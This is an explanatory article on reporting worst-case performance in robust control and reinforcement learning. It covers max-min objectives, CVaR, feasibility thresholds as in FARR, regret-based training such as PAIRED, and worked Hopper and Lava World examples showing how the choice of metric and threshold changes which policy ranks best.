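# Reporting worst-case performance over feasible environment parameters in robust control and reinforcement learning

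## What does a worst-case score over a set of environments measure?

A worst-case score is the lowest average performance that a controller reaches across a stated set of operating conditions. Engineers use it when they cannot know the exact properties of a machine or its surroundings in advance, as with an aircraft whose mass changes with its load or a walking robot on an unfamiliar floor. The practice began in robust control, a branch of control theory that treats the system as known only within limits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards, later adopted it for controllers trained in simulation. The score is a lower bound on average performance only for the conditions in the set.

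### The Hopper and its parameters

A common test subject is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of benchmark tasks for the physics simulator MuJoCo, describes it as a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that has to hop forward. Its controller receives 11 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body parts, and returns three torques, one for each hinge. A controller that turns observations into actions in this way is called a policy, written π. It may be a hand-designed control law or a trained neural network.

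The simulator gives a reward at every time step. In the version of the task that Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used for *EPOpt*, a training method for robust policies, the reward is the forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque, plus 1 for staying upright. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the robot falls. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. (Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1.) A Hopper that stands still for the full episode collects almost 1,000, and one that travels at speed 2 without falling collects almost 3,000. One that travels at that speed but falls after 100 steps collects about 300, far less than the one that stood still.

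An environment parameter, θ, specifies one variation of the task. For the Hopper robot, θ can be the pair of ground friction and torso mass. In one of their test sets, Zouitine and colleagues varied both quantities from 0.1 to 3.0, and all the pairs within those limits form the uncertainty set, Θ. Their default values are 1.00 for friction and 3.53 for torso mass. The default robot is therefore heavier than any robot in the set, and a worst-case score over this Θ does not directly measure its performance. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass from 3 to 9 and friction from 1.5 to 2.5, along with two properties of the joints. Both tests use the Hopper, but their torso mass ranges overlap only at 3.0, so their worst-case scores apply to almost entirely different conditions.

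### An average inside a minimum

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π when the parameter is θ. The worst-case average return of π is then

W(π) = minimum over θ in Θ of U(π, θ).

For one fixed θ, U averages over the random starting posture, noise in the physics, and any randomness in the policy's own choices. The worst-case score is the smallest value of U across the environments, and taking this minimum involves no randomness. In the basic form of the test, θ stays the same for a whole episode. Parameters that change from step to step need a different search for the worst environment.

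Suppose that at friction 0.2 and torso mass 3.0, a policy with a fast gait slips early in eight episodes out of ten, returning 300 each time, and completes the other two with a return of 3,300. Its expected return there is 900, although no episode comes near that value. If 900 is also the lowest expected return anywhere in Θ, the policy's worst-case average return is 900. The average return is then at least 900 at every friction and mass pair in Θ, but a single run can still return only 300.

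Published work does not always distinguish the worst case across environments from poor outcomes within one. Rajeswaran and colleagues used the tenth percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case. For one simulated robot with fixed properties, that percentile reflects only the variation in starting conditions within that environment.

Adding environments to Θ can lower W but never raise it. A single environment where no policy can succeed, such as a floor too slippery to hop on, gives every policy a similarly low score, which is the argument for including only feasible parameters. W also depends on only one environment for each policy, and that environment can differ between policies.

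### How the average, the worst case and CVaR can disagree

The table gives invented expected returns for two Hopper policies in four environments. Policy A has a fast gait, and Policy B takes short, careful hops.

| Friction, torso mass | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.0 | 3,400 | 1,900 |
| 2.5, 1.5 | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| 0.2, 3.0 | 900 | 1,800 |
| **Average** | **2,475** | **1,625** |
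| **Worst case** | **900** | **1,300** |
| **CVaR, worst half** | **1,650** | **1,400** |

Policy A's average score is 850 higher than policy B's, but its worst-case score is 400 lower. Policy A does worst on the slippery floor, while policy B does worst on the high-friction floor.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two measures. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the expected return over the lowest fraction α of the distribution of returns. With the four environments weighted equally and α = 1/2, CVaR is the mean of the two lowest values in each column, and policy A scores higher. With α = 1/4, only the lowest value remains, so CVaR equals the worst case and policy B scores higher. With α = 1, CVaR equals the average. A reported CVaR is therefore hard to interpret without its α.

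The same paper also describes CVaR as a worst case over weights. An imagined adversary tries to lower the return by shifting probability towards bad outcomes, up to a limit. When α is one half, the adversary can at most double the weight of any environment, from one quarter to one half, so it lowers the return most by putting all the weight on the two worst environments.

Computing the average or CVaR requires a probability for each environment, while computing the minimum requires only knowing which environments are in the set. This is useful when the probabilities are unknown, but it also means that an environment that almost never occurs counts as much as the most common one.

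Rajeswaran and colleagues trained Hopper policies on CVaR at several levels and tested them on a grid of robots. Training on the worst 40 percent of cases gave a mean return of 3,126 and a tenth percentile of 1,241. Training on the worst 10 percent lowered the mean by about 2 percent, to 3,063, and more than doubled the tenth percentile, to 2,848. These results are for the Hopper only, and the lowest return on the grid could follow a different pattern from the tenth percentile. Their algorithm also differs slightly from its own definition. It runs one episode in each of 240 sampled robots and learns from the episodes with the lowest returns, so an easy robot can count as a hard case if its episode goes badly by chance.

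### Goals, and what the policy can observe

The parameter θ in U(π, θ) can include more than physical properties. In Lanier and colleagues' formulation, it may set the dynamics, the starting state, the observations and the reward. If the Hopper has to stop at a mark on the ground, the mark's position becomes a third entry in θ, and the reward depends on the distance to the mark. The minimum is then taken over friction, mass and goal together. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) likewise takes one minimum over uncertain dynamics and rewards. *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), includes both moved goals and changes in gravity or friction in the same test system.

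The score depends heavily on whether the policy can observe θ. In Zouitine and colleagues' Hopper it cannot, because the 11 observed numbers include neither friction nor mass. A slippery floor may still be detectable from the way the foot slides. A hidden goal can be much harder to handle. If the mark may lie to the left or to the right and no observation depends on which, a policy that always heads right fails whenever the mark is on the left, however well it hops. Its worst-case score is then low because it lacks information, and better control would not raise it.

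Memory can partly make up for not knowing the environment's parameters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example in which a policy repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and a fixed hidden parameter determines which. A policy without memory can do no better in the worst case than pick at random each time, for a worst-case return of ½·γ/(1 − γ²). A policy with memory can guess once, observe the resulting state, and choose correctly from then on, for a worst-case return of γ·(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)). With γ = 0.9 and the same uncertainty set, these returns are about 2.37 and 4.29, and a policy that knew the parameter from the start would get 4.74.

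*PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes a common strategy in robotics in which designers train a policy that takes the hidden parameters θ as an input, then estimate θ from the history of observations at test time. Comparing such a policy with one that reacts only to the current observation partly measures how much each can learn about θ.

### The max-min objective and where it came from

To test a finished policy, one needs only the minimum. To design a policy for the worst case, one also has to search over policies:

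maximum over π of [ minimum over θ in Θ of U(π, θ) ].

This is the max-min objective, and its standard form in sequential decision problems is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In the robust version, those probabilities are known only to lie in some set. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005) defined the value of a policy as its minimum expected reward over that set and looked for the policy with the highest value. The motive was that analysts estimate the probabilities from past data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly when they are slightly wrong.

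*Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) treats decision-making with uncertain transition probabilities as a robust control problem. In its path-planning example, the robust strategy had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary one, even with only a crude guess at the level of uncertainty. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, formulates the problem as a game in which a controller minimises cost and "nature" maximises it. Work on uncertain transition probabilities goes back at least to Satia and Lave (1973).

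Rajeswaran and colleagues note that robust control typically assumes no probability distribution over tasks and analyzes the worst case, mostly for linear systems or problems with finitely many states. They present their own CVaR objective as a softer version of robust control's max-min objective. Control engineers also often compute a guaranteed bound on the worst case, whereas a benchmark reports the lowest score observed in its tests.

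The worst-case score in the classical theory can differ from the one in a test over friction and mass. Iyengar needed an independence condition, "rectangularity", under which the choice of transition probabilities in one state does not restrict the choice in any other. Ground friction violates this condition because one coefficient governs every contact of the foot. If a different friction could be chosen for each posture of the robot, the minimum would cover all the options in Θ and many more, so it could only be equal or lower. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, observe that policies designed for the independent case are very conservative, especially when the set is large.

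### Training for the average, and when each number is useful

Domain randomization, the most familiar way to prepare a policy for varied conditions, does not use the max-min objective. The simulator draws new parameters at random, typically once per episode, and the policy trains on the resulting environments. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as the average return over the whole family of environments. A policy trained this way may have a good worst-case score, but the training does not optimize for it.

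The benchmark results of Zouitine and colleagues contain the kind of reversal shown in the invented table. They rescaled every score so that 0 stands for TD3, a standard learning algorithm that they trained only at the default parameters, and 1 stands for M2TD3, a variant trained against a worst-case adversary. On a Hopper with varying friction, torso mass and thigh mass, domain randomization scored 2.08 on average and 0.86 in the worst case. Its worst-case score is only 0.14 below M2TD3's, which is small compared with the spread between training runs (0.82 for domain randomization and 0.65 for M2TD3), so it is uncertain which of the two does better in the worst case. The reversal is clearer for RARL, in which an adversary pushes the robot during training. RARL scored 0.50 above TD3 in the worst case and 0.99 below it on average.

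*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy optimised across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot and lose precision in tasks that need fast, accurate motion.

A worst-case score is worth its drawbacks when the conditions of use are unknown and failure would do serious harm. Lanier and colleagues say that optimising the average may be unacceptable where safety, regulation or the importance of the mission requires good performance in environments that would carry little weight in the average, and where nobody can validate the policy sufficiently beforehand. An aircraft controller, for example, has to handle rare loadings as well as the usual ones, because many smooth flights do not make up for a crash.

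An average is more useful than a worst-case score when the tester knows roughly how often each condition will occur and when gains in one place can offset losses in another. For example, a warehouse operator running several hundred robots on floors it has already measured cares about total output. If one robot in a hundred slows down on a worn patch, the average includes that loss in proportion, whereas the worst-case score would reflect only performance on that patch.

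A paper's stated objective does not determine which of these numbers it reports. Chen and colleagues introduce robust decision problems with the max-min formula, citing Iyengar as well as Nilim and El Ghaoui. But their main comparison, which covers 20 algorithms and 220 test configurations, averages scores over the configurations, then the types of change, then the tasks. Averaging is a sensible way to survey how many methods cope with many kinds of change, but it does not show a buyer whether the robot falls over at a particular value of friction.

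## Why leave out environments in which no policy can succeed?

One impossible environment can make a worst-case score useless for comparing policies. Suppose the invented Hopper table had a fifth environment, with a headwind so strong that any robot falls within a few steps, and every policy had a return of 20 there. The worst-case scores of Policies A and B would drop from 900 and 1,300 to 20.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) describes the same problem for a self-driving car. Its objective gives a run 0 if the car stays safe and −1 if it ever enters an unsafe state. Suppose the uncertainty set includes an extreme snowstorm combined with a high starting speed, so that the car is certain to lose traction. Every policy then has a worst case of −1, so a policy that does nothing scores as well as any other. In training,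 an adversary that looks for the worst conditions can pick these conditions every time, so that the policy never learns to drive in good weather.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes training the Hopper robot against an adversary that applied extra torques to its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the adversary's strength rose from a tenth of the robot's to match it. At full strength, an adversary trained only to lower the reward could make the task impossible. The robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training, and the resulting policy did poorly in later tests with other masses and friction coefficients.

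A designer can sometimes solve the problem by hand, for example by capping the force. Lanier and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when the adversary controls many coefficients, layouts and events at once. In a simulated warehouse, an item may be unreachable only because of a particular combination of shelf positions and traffic, and no simple limit on any one parameter would rule that out.

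### Feasibility at a threshold λ

Lanier and colleagues instead rule out environments by what a policy could achieve in them. They call a parameter θ λ-feasible if a best response to θ, meaning the policy with the highest expected return when the environment is fixed at θ, earns at least λ. With BR(θ) for the best response, the feasible set is

F(λ) = { θ in Θ : U(BR(θ), θ) ≥ λ },

and the score of a policy π is its worst-case average return over that set:

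minimum over θ in F(λ) of U(π, θ).

Setting λ = 1,000 excludes the headwind from the Hopper example because even the best policy for that environment gets a return of only 20. If the other four environments are feasible, the scores go back to 900 and 1,300.

The definition allows Policy A's score of 900 to be below λ because the threshold applies to a specialist trained for one environment, while the tested policy must work in all of them, possibly without observing θ. A policy also cannot improve its score by failing badly in some environment, since the definition excludes an environment only if the best policy for it scores below λ.

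Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the training method that Lanier and colleagues built on this definition, is a game between a policy and an adversary. The adversary chooses a probability distribution over θ to minimise the policy's expected return, and it may put probability only on feasible parameters. The difficulty is that nobody knows the feasible set in advance. FARR therefore lets the adversary choose any θ but changes the payoff:

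- if θ is infeasible, the policy receives a large constant C, whatever it does;
- if θ is feasible, the policy receives U(π, θ) as before.

The game is zero-sum, so the adversary loses whatever the policy gains, and C penalizes the adversary for choosing an infeasible θ. If C is larger than any return the policy could earn, the adversary does better with any feasible θ than with any infeasible one, whatever the policy. If at least one parameter is feasible, an optimal adversary therefore puts no probability on infeasible ones, and any equilibrium of the game with the penalty is also an equilibrium of the game with the infeasible parameters removed.

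The policy can train on the ordinary reward because its actions don't affect the penalty. But the method requires knowing whether each θ the adversary proposes is feasible. Lanier and colleagues estimate this by training a separate policy for each θ.

### The cabinet game

A small game based on an example from Lanier and colleagues shows the effect of the fine. An adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. A robot cannot see where the bowl is and has to decide whether to try to fetch it. It receives a penalty for a failed attempt at the locked cabinet. The payoffs in this table are invented but follow that description, with a feasibility threshold of λ = 1 and C = 500.

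| Robot's choice | Left | Middle | Right (locked) | Right, with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fetch the bowl | 2 | 1 | −1 | 500 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In the original game, trying has a worst case of −1 and leaving the bowl has a worst case of 0, so the robot should never try. If the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet at least two-thirds of the time, an attempt earns at most 0 on average, even if the bowl is in the easy left cabinet the rest of the time.

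The best response to the locked cabinet is to leave the bowl, which returns 0. This is below λ, so the fine applies and both entries in that column become 500. The adversary now does best with the middle cabinet, where the robot earns 1 by trying and 0 by not trying, so the robot should always try. Its worst case over the feasible cabinets is 1. If the kitchen's users only put the bowl in a cabinet that opens, the cautious policy from the original game fails every time for no benefit.

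### Lava World

An impossible environment does more than produce a tie in Lava World, a gridworld that Lanier and colleagues designed. The robot starts at a fixed cell on a small platform surrounded by lava in a 5 × 5 grid. The adversary places a goal, which the robot cannot see, in any of the other 24 cells. Each step that does not reach the goal gives a reward of −1. A step into lava gives −15 and ends the episode, even if the goal is in that cell. Otherwise the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 20 steps. With the threshold set at λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible.

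In a simple invented example, a platform is two cells by three, and every cell touches lava. Of the 24 possible goals, five are on the platform and 19 are in lava. A robot can visit the other five platform cells in five steps by walking in a loop, and it can keep walking if it hasn't found the goal.

| Policy | Goal in lava | Worst goal on the platform | Average over all 24 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
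| Jump into lava at once | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Search in a fixed direction | −20 | −4 | −16.25 |
| Search in a random direction | −20 | −2 | −16.25 |

When goals may lie in lava, no policy can have a worst case above −15, because the best possible return for such a goal is −15, which the robot gets by jumping in at once. A robot that searches the platform first and never jumps loses 20, as does one that gives up after five fruitless steps and then jumps (5 + 15). The max-min objective therefore favours the policy that loses least when failure is unavoidable.

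With lava goals excluded, jumping still returns −15, but searching does much better. A fixed route returns −4 at worst, because it finds the last cell on the fifth step, after four steps with a reward of −1 each. Choosing the direction at random raises the worst-case average return to −2. This average is the same for every goal on the platform, because a cell reached late in one direction is reached early in the other.

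Lanier and colleagues compared four training objectives on their own version of the platform and scored each by its worst-case return over the feasible goals. Under the minimax objective, the max-min objective over all of Θ, the adversary learned to choose only goals in the lava, and the policy learned to jump in immediately. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour because most of the goals it drew were in lava. Jumping also has the better average in the invented version, −15 against −16.25. Training on regret produced a mixture of mostly safe goals, but the policy's worst-case return was still below the best possible. FARR had the highest worst-case return, and its policy searched the platform.

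This result also depended on the training procedure. The FARR, minimax and regret runs used Policy Space Response Oracles, which keeps a growing collection of policies and environments and repeatedly solves the game between them. When Lanier and colleagues trained the policy and the adversary continuously against each other, FARR's worst-case return over feasible goals never rose above −9. The policies were nearly deterministic for most of the training, and an adversary can easily hide the goal from a predictable search.

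### Regret, a remedy without a threshold

Regret deals with impossible environments in another way. The regret of a policy π at θ is the gap between the best achievable return and its own:

regret(π, θ) = U(BR(θ), θ) − U(π, θ).

The minimax-regret objective, which doesn't require setting λ, selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret over Θ. If every policy returns 20 in the headwind, every policy has zero regret there, so the headwind doesn't affect which policy is selected.

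The next table adds an invented best achievable return to each of the Hopper environments.

| Friction, torso mass | Best achievable | A: return | A: regret | B: return | B: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.0 | 4,000 | 3,400 | 600 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 2.5, 1.5 | 3,300 | 3,200 | 100 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.2, 3.0 | 1,900 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 100 |
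| Strong headwind | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Policy A has the smaller maximum regret, 1,000 against 2,100, although Policy B has the higher worst-case return over the feasible environments. Which environment is worst for Policy B also depends on the criterion. Its return is lowest on the high-friction floor, but its regret is largest in the first environment, where it earns 600 more than on the high-friction floor but 2,100 less than the best policy for that environment.

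Dennis and colleagues turned regret into a training method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). An exact regret requires the best response to every environment, so PAIRED trains a second policy, the antagonist, alongside the main one. In each round:

1. An adversary proposes an environment.
2. Both policies run several episodes in it.
3. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the main policy's average return.
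4. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the main policy trains to reduce it.

An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward because both policies fail. To get a reward, the adversary has to find a maze that the antagonist can solve and the main policy cannot. If the reward also includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest such maze, since the antagonist finishes it quickly. This makes regret a good source of training tasks, because the difficulty rises as the policy improves, but the environment with the highest regret can be fairly easy.

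Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies on hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's policies solved the Labyrinth maze in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for minimax training and none for domain randomization. On the maze called Maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18 percent of trials and the other two methods in none. These are success rates on a few chosen mazes, not worst cases over a set, so they are better evidence that regret helps train capable policies than that it measures robustness.

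There is also a theoretical argument for regret. Suppose that every return counts as either a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of returns within either group, and that a single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy then also succeeds wherever success is possible. The single policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, because its return and the best possible return in each environment are either both successes or both failures. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise the maximum regret.

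The worst-case return over all of Θ has no such property. In one of their examples, a first policy returns 0 in both of two environments, while a second returns 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. The first policy has the higher worst-case return, 0 against −1, although it never succeeds. The second has the lower maximum regret, 1 against 100. Choosing a policy by its average return can also go wrong. In another example with five environments, one policy returns 75 in each, which counts as a success, while five others each return 100 in four environments and fail with 0 in the remaining one. The unreliable policies have the higher average, 80.

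These conditions suit tasks with a goal to reach. But they don't suit the Hopper task, where returns can range from those of a quick fall to those of a fast run, or tasks where the policy can't observe a parameter and no single policy can succeed for all of its values.

An impossible environment has zero regret only if every policy does equally badly in it. In Lava World, when the goal is in lava, a robot gets a return of −20 if it searches the platform and −15 if it jumps, so searching has a regret of 5. On the invented platform, searching in a random direction has a regret of at most 2 for any safe goal, so its regret is highest for the lava goals. The robot can reduce its largest regret from 5 to about 4.2 by jumping straight into the lava one time in six, but its average return for every safe goal then falls from −2 to about −4.2. The theorem does not rule this out, because the expected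 return of a policy that randomises like this can lie between success and failure. A similar compromise would explain why regret training fell short in Lanier and colleagues' gridworld.

Regret is a better measure than worst-case return over feasible parameters when there is no defensible value for the threshold λ, or when the aim is to find out where more training would help most. Lanier and colleagues recommend regret for training a broadly capable policy when no task matters more than another. Worst-case return is better when somebody needs to know how badly the robot will perform, since a policy can have low regret and still get a very low return. It is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated best response. An error of 200 at one parameter changes the regret there by 200, but it changes whether that parameter counts as feasible only if the best response's return is within 200 of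 λ.

### Does leaving out hard cases hide danger?

One objection is that the excluded environments are the most dangerous ones, and that a manufacturer could raise its robot's score by declaring them infeasible. Lanier and colleagues consider the exclusion justified if at least one of two conditions holds.

One reason to leave them out is that the tester has a lower bound on the performance achievable in the real environment and sets the threshold λ at or below it. The real environment is then in the feasible set, whatever its exact parameters, and the excluded environments cannot occur in use. In the kitchen example, users never put the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the test can exclude that case.

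The other reason is that nobody prefers one policy to another when both have returns below λ. If a warehouse robot has no valid path to its target shelf, its operator may not care where it drives. This impossible case can occur, but leaving it out loses no information anyone would use.

The snowstorm can fail both tests. Roads do ice over, and even if no policy can avoid a collision, people care a great deal whether the car hits the barrier at 10 or at 100 kilometres an hour. If the evaluation leaves out the storm, the policy that brakes gets no credit for slowing the car. Even with the storm included, an objective that takes only the values 0 and −1 would give both policies the same score, so a tester who wants to compare them needs a reward that also measures the severity of the crash.

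Training makes this worse because FARR penalizes the adversary for proposing an infeasible environment. A policy may therefore get little or no training in such environments, and its behaviour there depends on whatever it learned elsewhere. The penalty is appropriate when the goal is in lava, where there is nothing useful to learn, but for a car that is about to crash, it removes training that could reduce the harm.

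A wrong bound on achievable performance causes a less visible error. Suppose a tester sets λ = 1,000 for the Hopper, believing that a good policy could always earn that much, but the floor where the robot will run is so slippery that the best possible return is 900. The test then excludes that floor, so a policy could score 1,300 over the feasible set and still fall immediately in actual use.

So and colleagues look for the largest subset of Θ on which one policy, which can observe θ, keeps the system safe in every environment. This requires no return threshold and suits problems where safety is binary. The resulting subset can inform a machine's operating limits, such as the speed above which a car should not drive on ice, but it doesn't specify what the car should do if it exceeds them.

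## How is the feasibility threshold chosen and checked?

Raising the feasibility threshold λ can only shrink the feasible set. If λ₁ ≤ λ₂, then:

1. Every θ whose best response reaches λ₂ also has a best response that reaches λ₁, so F(λ₂) is a subset of F(λ₁).
2. The minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the whole set, so the worst-case score of a fixed policy stays the same or rises.

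The invented Hopper policies show how much a score can change while the policy stays the same. The best achievable returns in their five environments were 4,000, 3,300, 2,500, 1,900 (the slippery floor) and 20 (the headwind).

| Threshold λ | Environments left | Policy A, worst case | Policy B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 900 | 1,300 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
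| 3,000 | 2 | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 3,400 | 1,900 |

Raising λ from 1,000 to 2,000 changes which policy has the better worst case, from Policy B to Policy A, because the higher threshold removes the slippery floor on which Policy A does badly. Above 4,000, no environment is left and the worst-case return is undefined. Readers therefore need to know λ to interpret a worst-case return such as 2,400.

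The rule applies to a fixed policy. FARR uses λ during training, so it produces a different policy for each λ, and a policy trained with a higher λ can score lower if its training run was unlucky.

### Three robots in a random wind

Lanier and colleagues tested FARR on three MuJoCo robots: Hopper, Walker2D, and HalfCheetah. At every time step, the simulator draws a new horizontal force between −100 and 100 from a beta distribution and applies it to the robot's torso. The parameter θ is the pair (α, β), each between 0 and 10, that sets the shape of this distribution, and it stays fixed for the episode.

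With α = β = 10, most pushes are weak, with a standard deviation of about 22. With α = β = 0.01, nearly every push is at full strength, and its direction is random. With α = 10 and β = 0.01, the force on the robot is almost constant at 100.

To find the feasible set, Lanier and colleagues laid an 11 by 11 grid over α and β and trained seven best responses in each cell with different random seeds. A cell counted as feasible if the average final return of its seven runs reached λ. They then ran each tested policy for 100 episodes in every feasible cell and reported the lowest cell average. Training the best responses took 847 runs per robot, each of 6 or 7 million simulator steps, or about 5 billion steps for the Hopper alone. A grid with the same spacing over four parameters would have 14,641 cells instead of 121.

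| Robot | Thresholds tested | Rivals that caught up with FARR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1,000, 0, 1,000 | Regret, at 1,000 |
| Hopper | 200, 400, 600 | Domain randomization and regret, at 600 |
| Walker2D | 200, 400, 600 | None |

The thresholds are much lower than the returns in the invented example because episodes lasted only 200 steps. If the reward keeps its usual bonus of 1 per step for staying upright, a Hopper that stands still for the whole episode already earns about 200.

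Minimax training failed at every threshold on every robot because its adversary kept choosing the harshest winds, which lie outside every feasible set. The other methods matched training aimed at the feasible set only at a robot's highest threshold, where that set is smallest. This is probably because the remaining winds are mild enough for a policy to handle without such training.

FARR also had an advantage over the other methods because it trained with the same λ that defined the test. The experiment shows that this information helps when the adversary can choose impossible winds, but not that FARR would outperform minimax training with winds limited by hand to a moderate range. Lanier and colleagues accept that hand-set limits may be better when there are few parameters and nobody can derive λ from the problem's requirements.

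### What a weak trainer does to the score

Nobody can compute the exact best response for a simulated robot, so testers train a policy and use its return instead. Apart from sampling noise, that return is a lower bound on what is achievable. If the training method is weak, testers underestimate the best response and exclude hard cells that belong in the feasible set. Every tested policy's worst-case score then stays the same or rises, as it would if the testers had raised λ.

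Suppose that λ = 400 and that the seven training runs in one cell end with returns of 520, 500, 480, 450, 330, 290 and 160. Their average is 390, so the cell drops out, although four of the seven policies reached 400. Two policies under test have these worst-case returns:

| | Return in this cell | Lowest return in the other cells | Score without the cell | Score with the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
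| First policy | 150 | 260 | 260 | 150 |
| Second policy | 240 | 250 | 250 | 240 |

Leaving out the cell raises both scores and puts the wrong policy first. The first policy gains 110 points and the second only 10.

A cell is feasible if some policy can reach λ there, so the best of the seven runs fits the definition more closely than their average does. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a tester should run that policy again on fresh episodes before counting the cell as feasible. Lanier and colleagues also map how many of the seven runs reached λ in each cell, which shows where the boundary is uncertain.

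The lost cells are probably not a random sample. Lanier and colleagues trained the best responses with the same algorithm and settings as the tested policies, so if training fails to find a good best response for a given wind, it may well fail to produce a tested policy that handles that wind. Longer training may not help. PPO, the learning algorithm used in both studies, can settle on a poor policy when it starts directly on a very hard θ, especially if the task normally requires practice on easier cases first, as So and colleagues point out. With a fixed computing budget, longer training for each best response also means checking fewer parameters. In their comparison, So and colleagues gave FARR 50,000 PPO steps per best response, while Lanier and colleagues used millions of simulator steps, though the two papers may count steps differently.

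Estimates of the best response that take less computation are a poor basis for deciding which hard environments are feasible. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined methods that choose training environments by estimated regret. One common estimate subtracts the policy's predicted return from the highest return seen so far in an environment. They tested this estimate and one other on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. Neither reliably identified the levels that the robot solved only some of the time. On average, the policies already solved 84 to 97 percent of the levels that these methods had stored as worth practising. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current approximations of regret still fail to identify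 challenging levels.

### Counting θ as feasible if any method succeeds

So and colleagues study problems in which a run is either safe or unsafe. To score their methods, they count θ as feasible if any method in the comparison, including ablated versions of their own, kept the system safe there in any of its training runs. They do not train a specialist for each parameter.

That method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), uses similar reasoning during training. It keeps a list of the parameters at which the policy has been safe at least once and trains a classifier to predict which others are feasible. A safe run is reliable evidence of feasibility, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is still poor. FGE therefore trains the classifier on a mixture of listed parameters, which it always labels feasible, and parameters from recent runs, which it labels by outcome.

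If both kinds of example are equally common at some θ, and the policy was once safe there but now always fails, an ideal classifier outputs 0.5. This just meets the feasibility cut-off that So and colleagues used. An infeasible θ produces only unsafe runs, so the ideal classifier outputs 0 there.

FGE then draws 88 percent of its training environments from those the classifier labels infeasible, in case the policy can learn to handle them. Another 10 percent come from a store of feasible parameters that the policy had been handling badly, and the remaining 2 percent from the original distribution.

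Three of the measures that So and colleagues report are:

- **Safety rate:** the share of feasible parameters at which the method is safe.
- **Coverage gain:** the same share, counting only feasible parameters at which domain randomization failed in every training run.
- **Coverage loss:** the share of parameters at which the method is unsafe, among those that domain randomization made safe in at least one run.

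All three are averages over the original distribution of θ, so they can differ greatly from a worst case. In ToyLevels, a simple task in which a falling agent steers past obstacles, 90 percent of starting positions are easy, 0.01 percent are hard and 9.99 percent are infeasible. A policy that is safe from every easy start and no hard one has a safety rate of 90/90.01, or 99.99 percent, but its worst case over the feasible set is a crash. If domain randomization also fails at all the hard starts, the policy's coverage gain is 0, which shows the failure that the high safety rate obscures.

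FGE had a safety rate near 100 percent on all five main tasks, which include a Hopper near a gap between two platforms and an aircraft flying in formation. On the harder tasks, the other methods' coverage gains were 40 to 90 percent below FGE's. RARL, the adversarial method, had the second-highest coverage gain on three of the five tasks but consistently had the worst coverage loss. It learned to handle some hard conditions but failed under some that domain randomization could handle. Each result comes from three training runs.

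The figure of nearly 100 percent depends on which methods were compared. On every main task except ToyLevels, FGE accounted for almost all of the parameters that only one method made safe. Including FGE therefore enlarged the feasible set against which So and colleagues scored every method. In an invented example, domain randomization is safe at 600 of 1,000 equally likely parameters, a rival at those and 50 more, FGE at those and another 250, and a later method at all 1,000.

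| Methods entered | Feasible parameters | Domain randomization, safety rate | Rival, safety rate | FGE, safety rate | Rival, coverage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, rival | 650 | 92% | 100% | not entered | 100% |
| The same and FGE | 900 | 67% | 72% | 100% | 17% |
| The same and the later method | 1,000 | 60% | 65% | 90% | 13% |

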